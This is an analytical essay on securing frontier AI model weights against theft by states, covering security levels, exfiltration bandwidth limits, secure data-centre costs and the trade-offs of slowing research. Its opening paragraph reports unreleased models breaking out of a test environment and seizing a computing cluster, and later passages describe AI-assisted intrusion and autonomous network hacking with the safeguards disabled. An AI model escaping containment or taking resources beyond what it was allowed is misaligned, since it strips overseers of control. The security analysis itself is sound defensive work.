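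Two incidents in the summer of 2026 exposed weaknesses at OpenAI. In the first, researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to get into an employee's account and then the company's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaws and paid the researchers $6,500. In the second, which IFP describes, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Neither incident involved a theft of weights, but a state's intelligence service has far more time and money than Hacktron.

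The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public since. Kelley (2026) reported in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* that, in September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" copying through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs.

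The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that the weights are safe. A victim may not notice a theft or may keep it quiet, and an intelligence service could use a stolen model without giving it to its country's AI companies. Or perhaps nobody has tried very hard. Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently. If so, the leaders are currently protected by a lack of interest, which could change as soon as they have a model that can automate research.

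### Weak protection for the first research models

Ryan Greenblatt predicted roughly this situation after DeepSeek's early successes, in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. He expected companies to have security of SL3 or below when their models made AI research labour ten times as fast, so a state could easily steal those models if it wanted to. Models better than the top human experts might have SL4 protection, but he thought a state would probably steal those too. He expected security to be good enough only for models far beyond human ability, partly because AI would have helped to build it.

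The first part of the prediction looks roughly correct. If Cotra and Anthropic's staff are right that AI already makes researchers about ten times as fast, models of the first kind may already exist, and their developers can't yet keep out a well-resourced state.

Greenblatt already expected China to steal the most important models, so DeepSeek's success did little to change his view of the race. He thought compute would account for most of the difference between the US and China. He concluded that stronger Chinese companies made security "somewhat less appealing" and political support for it harder to win. But he still considered modest improvements in security important, and strong security very important before AI became vastly superhuman.

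Stronger followers affect the value of a delay in two opposite ways. They need less time to build their own models, which lowers the maximum gain from a delay. They also need less time to put a stolen model to use, as Greenblatt noted, so an undelayed theft does more harm. The first effect is larger while followers keep up on their own, but the second would matter more if automated research left even the best followers far behind.

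### Whether a determined state can be held off

Some people doubt that any company could keep out one of the most capable states. An attacker can try many ways in and has to succeed only once. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite Iran's efforts to protect it. A company also has to use its weights all day, so it can't lock them away. When strict security gets in the way of the work, an organisation may adopt a weaker version under the same name.

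In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage agrees that security is hard and that companies will never keep most of their methods secret, but he thinks they can protect their most important weights. Weights are enormous files that hardly anyone needs to handle directly, since researchers and customers need only a model's answers. A developer could therefore let answers out of a data centre while making it physically impossible to send the weights out quickly. Brundage points out that companies already guard the cryptographic keys that internet security depends on, and that nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on an American city.

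Both comparisons are loose. Nuclear weapons mostly sit still, and a cryptographic key is small enough to keep inside a single device, but a research model has to run on thousands of chips while people and other programs send it work. The argument about file size is much better, and it also gives a way to estimate the delay.

To keep a thief from moving two terabytes of weights out in less than six months, a developer would have to limit the data leaving the data centre to about 11 gigabytes a day, or roughly one megabit per second. A thief willing to accept a slightly worse model could store each number less precisely, shrink the file to a quarter of its size and finish in six weeks, so the limit should be lower still. Such a limit would be hard to apply to a popular chatbot, because a billion users who each received four kilobytes of text a day, or several hundred words, would together receive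 twice as much data each day as the weights contain. It would suit a model used only inside the company much better, so a leader that withheld its best research model could also protect it more easily. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Delaying theft takes less security than preventing it, though much of the argument over whether security can work is about prevention. Suppose a state's spies have a 50% chance of success each month and its own developers are eight months behind the leader. The leader would keep its weights to itself for an average of two of those eight months. Reducing the monthly chance to 5% would raise the average to 6.7 months, even though the spies would still probably succeed within 14 months. So security that eventually fails can still provide most of the benefit of perfect security.

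A longer lag makes this harder. If the state's developers were 20 months behind, the same 5% chance would leave the leader only 12.8 of those months on average. If automated research makes the lag grow, a given level of protection gains more months but falls further short of what perfect protection would gain.

### Better tools for attackers

AI is also making attacks easier. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in December, describes a test in which OpenAI's models attacked a company network built without a deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help.

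The researchers had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The test also used an ordinary company network, whereas an SL5 network would have no outside connections. The result is therefore weak evidence about SL5, but it is bad news for companies with much weaker security. If Chinese models keep trailing American ones by six to eight months, Chinese hackers could have similar tools by the summer of 2027.

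Defenders can use the same models, and the leader gets them first. In April, Lohn thought it was unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Attackers were mostly experimenting with it, while it was finding more flaws than software maintainers could fix. A leader that used its lead to repair its own systems would have an advantage, but only until the follower's models caught up.

### The price of a secure data centre

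RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that a developer or government could build now with proven technology. It would run finished models behind strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a larger version. Anthropic earns more than $345 million in three days. RAND's researchers have high confidence that such a facility could keep weights secret for five years, far longer than the delays in any of the examples above.

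But the facility would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Those limits are acceptable for running a finished model in an emergency, but AI research involves constantly changing software and training new models. Securing one copy of the weights also gains nothing if the company keeps another in its ordinary data centres.

Facilities that could do the work of a leading AI company would cost much more. Nevo estimates that a full-scale government programme would cost tens of billions of dollars, and thinks the country would need years to be ready. Owners can't easily add some of the protections to data centres they are already building. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the current wave of construction is not on track to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from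 the start. Chips with the necessary protections also take years to develop.

The schedule is therefore a bigger problem than the money. Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, while OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If both meet their targets, the automated researcher could still arrive before SL5 security is ready. The task force also wants a company to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. If research were moving at five times today's pace, a six-month switch would leave exposed what would now take 30 months to achieve, as much progress as the six-month delay was supposed to withhold.

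### What security costs the leader in speed

Strict security would also slow the leader's own research. Under Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the weights would stay in isolated enclaves, each within a single building, and the company would have to test and sign every piece of code before it could run there. A company might no longer be able to train one model across several distant data centres, because the data would have to travel on encrypted disks. To reduce the burden, the draft would let AI systems run their experiments outside the enclaves. It leaves open whether private companies could vet their staff well enough without the government's help. Brundage notes that American AI companies depend on many foreign researchers, so if they required a security clearance for everyone, they could lose the talent that gave them their lead.

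How much slowdown is worth accepting depends on the chance of a theft. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, security slows its research by 10%, and the rival keeps progressing at the leader's original pace. After a year, its lead has shrunk by 1.2 months to 6.8 months. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead and security is certain to prevent it, the slowdown is worthwhile when the chance of a theft that year without the security is above 15%. A 50% slowdown would leave a lead of only two months, so the chance would have to be above 75%. The true thresholds would be higher because real security can fail, though they would be lowered if the rival learns from the leader and so slows down with it.

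Nobody has measured how much SL5 would slow research. OpenAI's new security rules in August suggest the slowdown can be large at first but partly avoidable, since other research projects soon used most of the compute that the rules freed.

A company's closest domestic rivals are also only a few months behind, and if it alone adopts strict security, they can overtake it without stealing anything. Brundage considers a measure that halves a company's speed "simply untenable" for this reason. Nevo adds that the company bears only a small part of the harm that a theft would do to the country. A 10% slowdown that is clearly worthwhile for the United States could therefore be a poor choice for any one American company, unless the government imposes the same rules on all of them or pays for the protection.

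Automation could reduce some of these burdens. If copies of a model did the research inside an isolated data centre, fewer people would need access to the weights, and there would be less risk from staff carrying phones, going home at night or changing employers. But if those copies write code ten times as fast as the people they replace, the company will have ten times as much code to check before any of it can run beside the weights. People could not keep up, so the company would have to slow its research or let its models do most of the checking.
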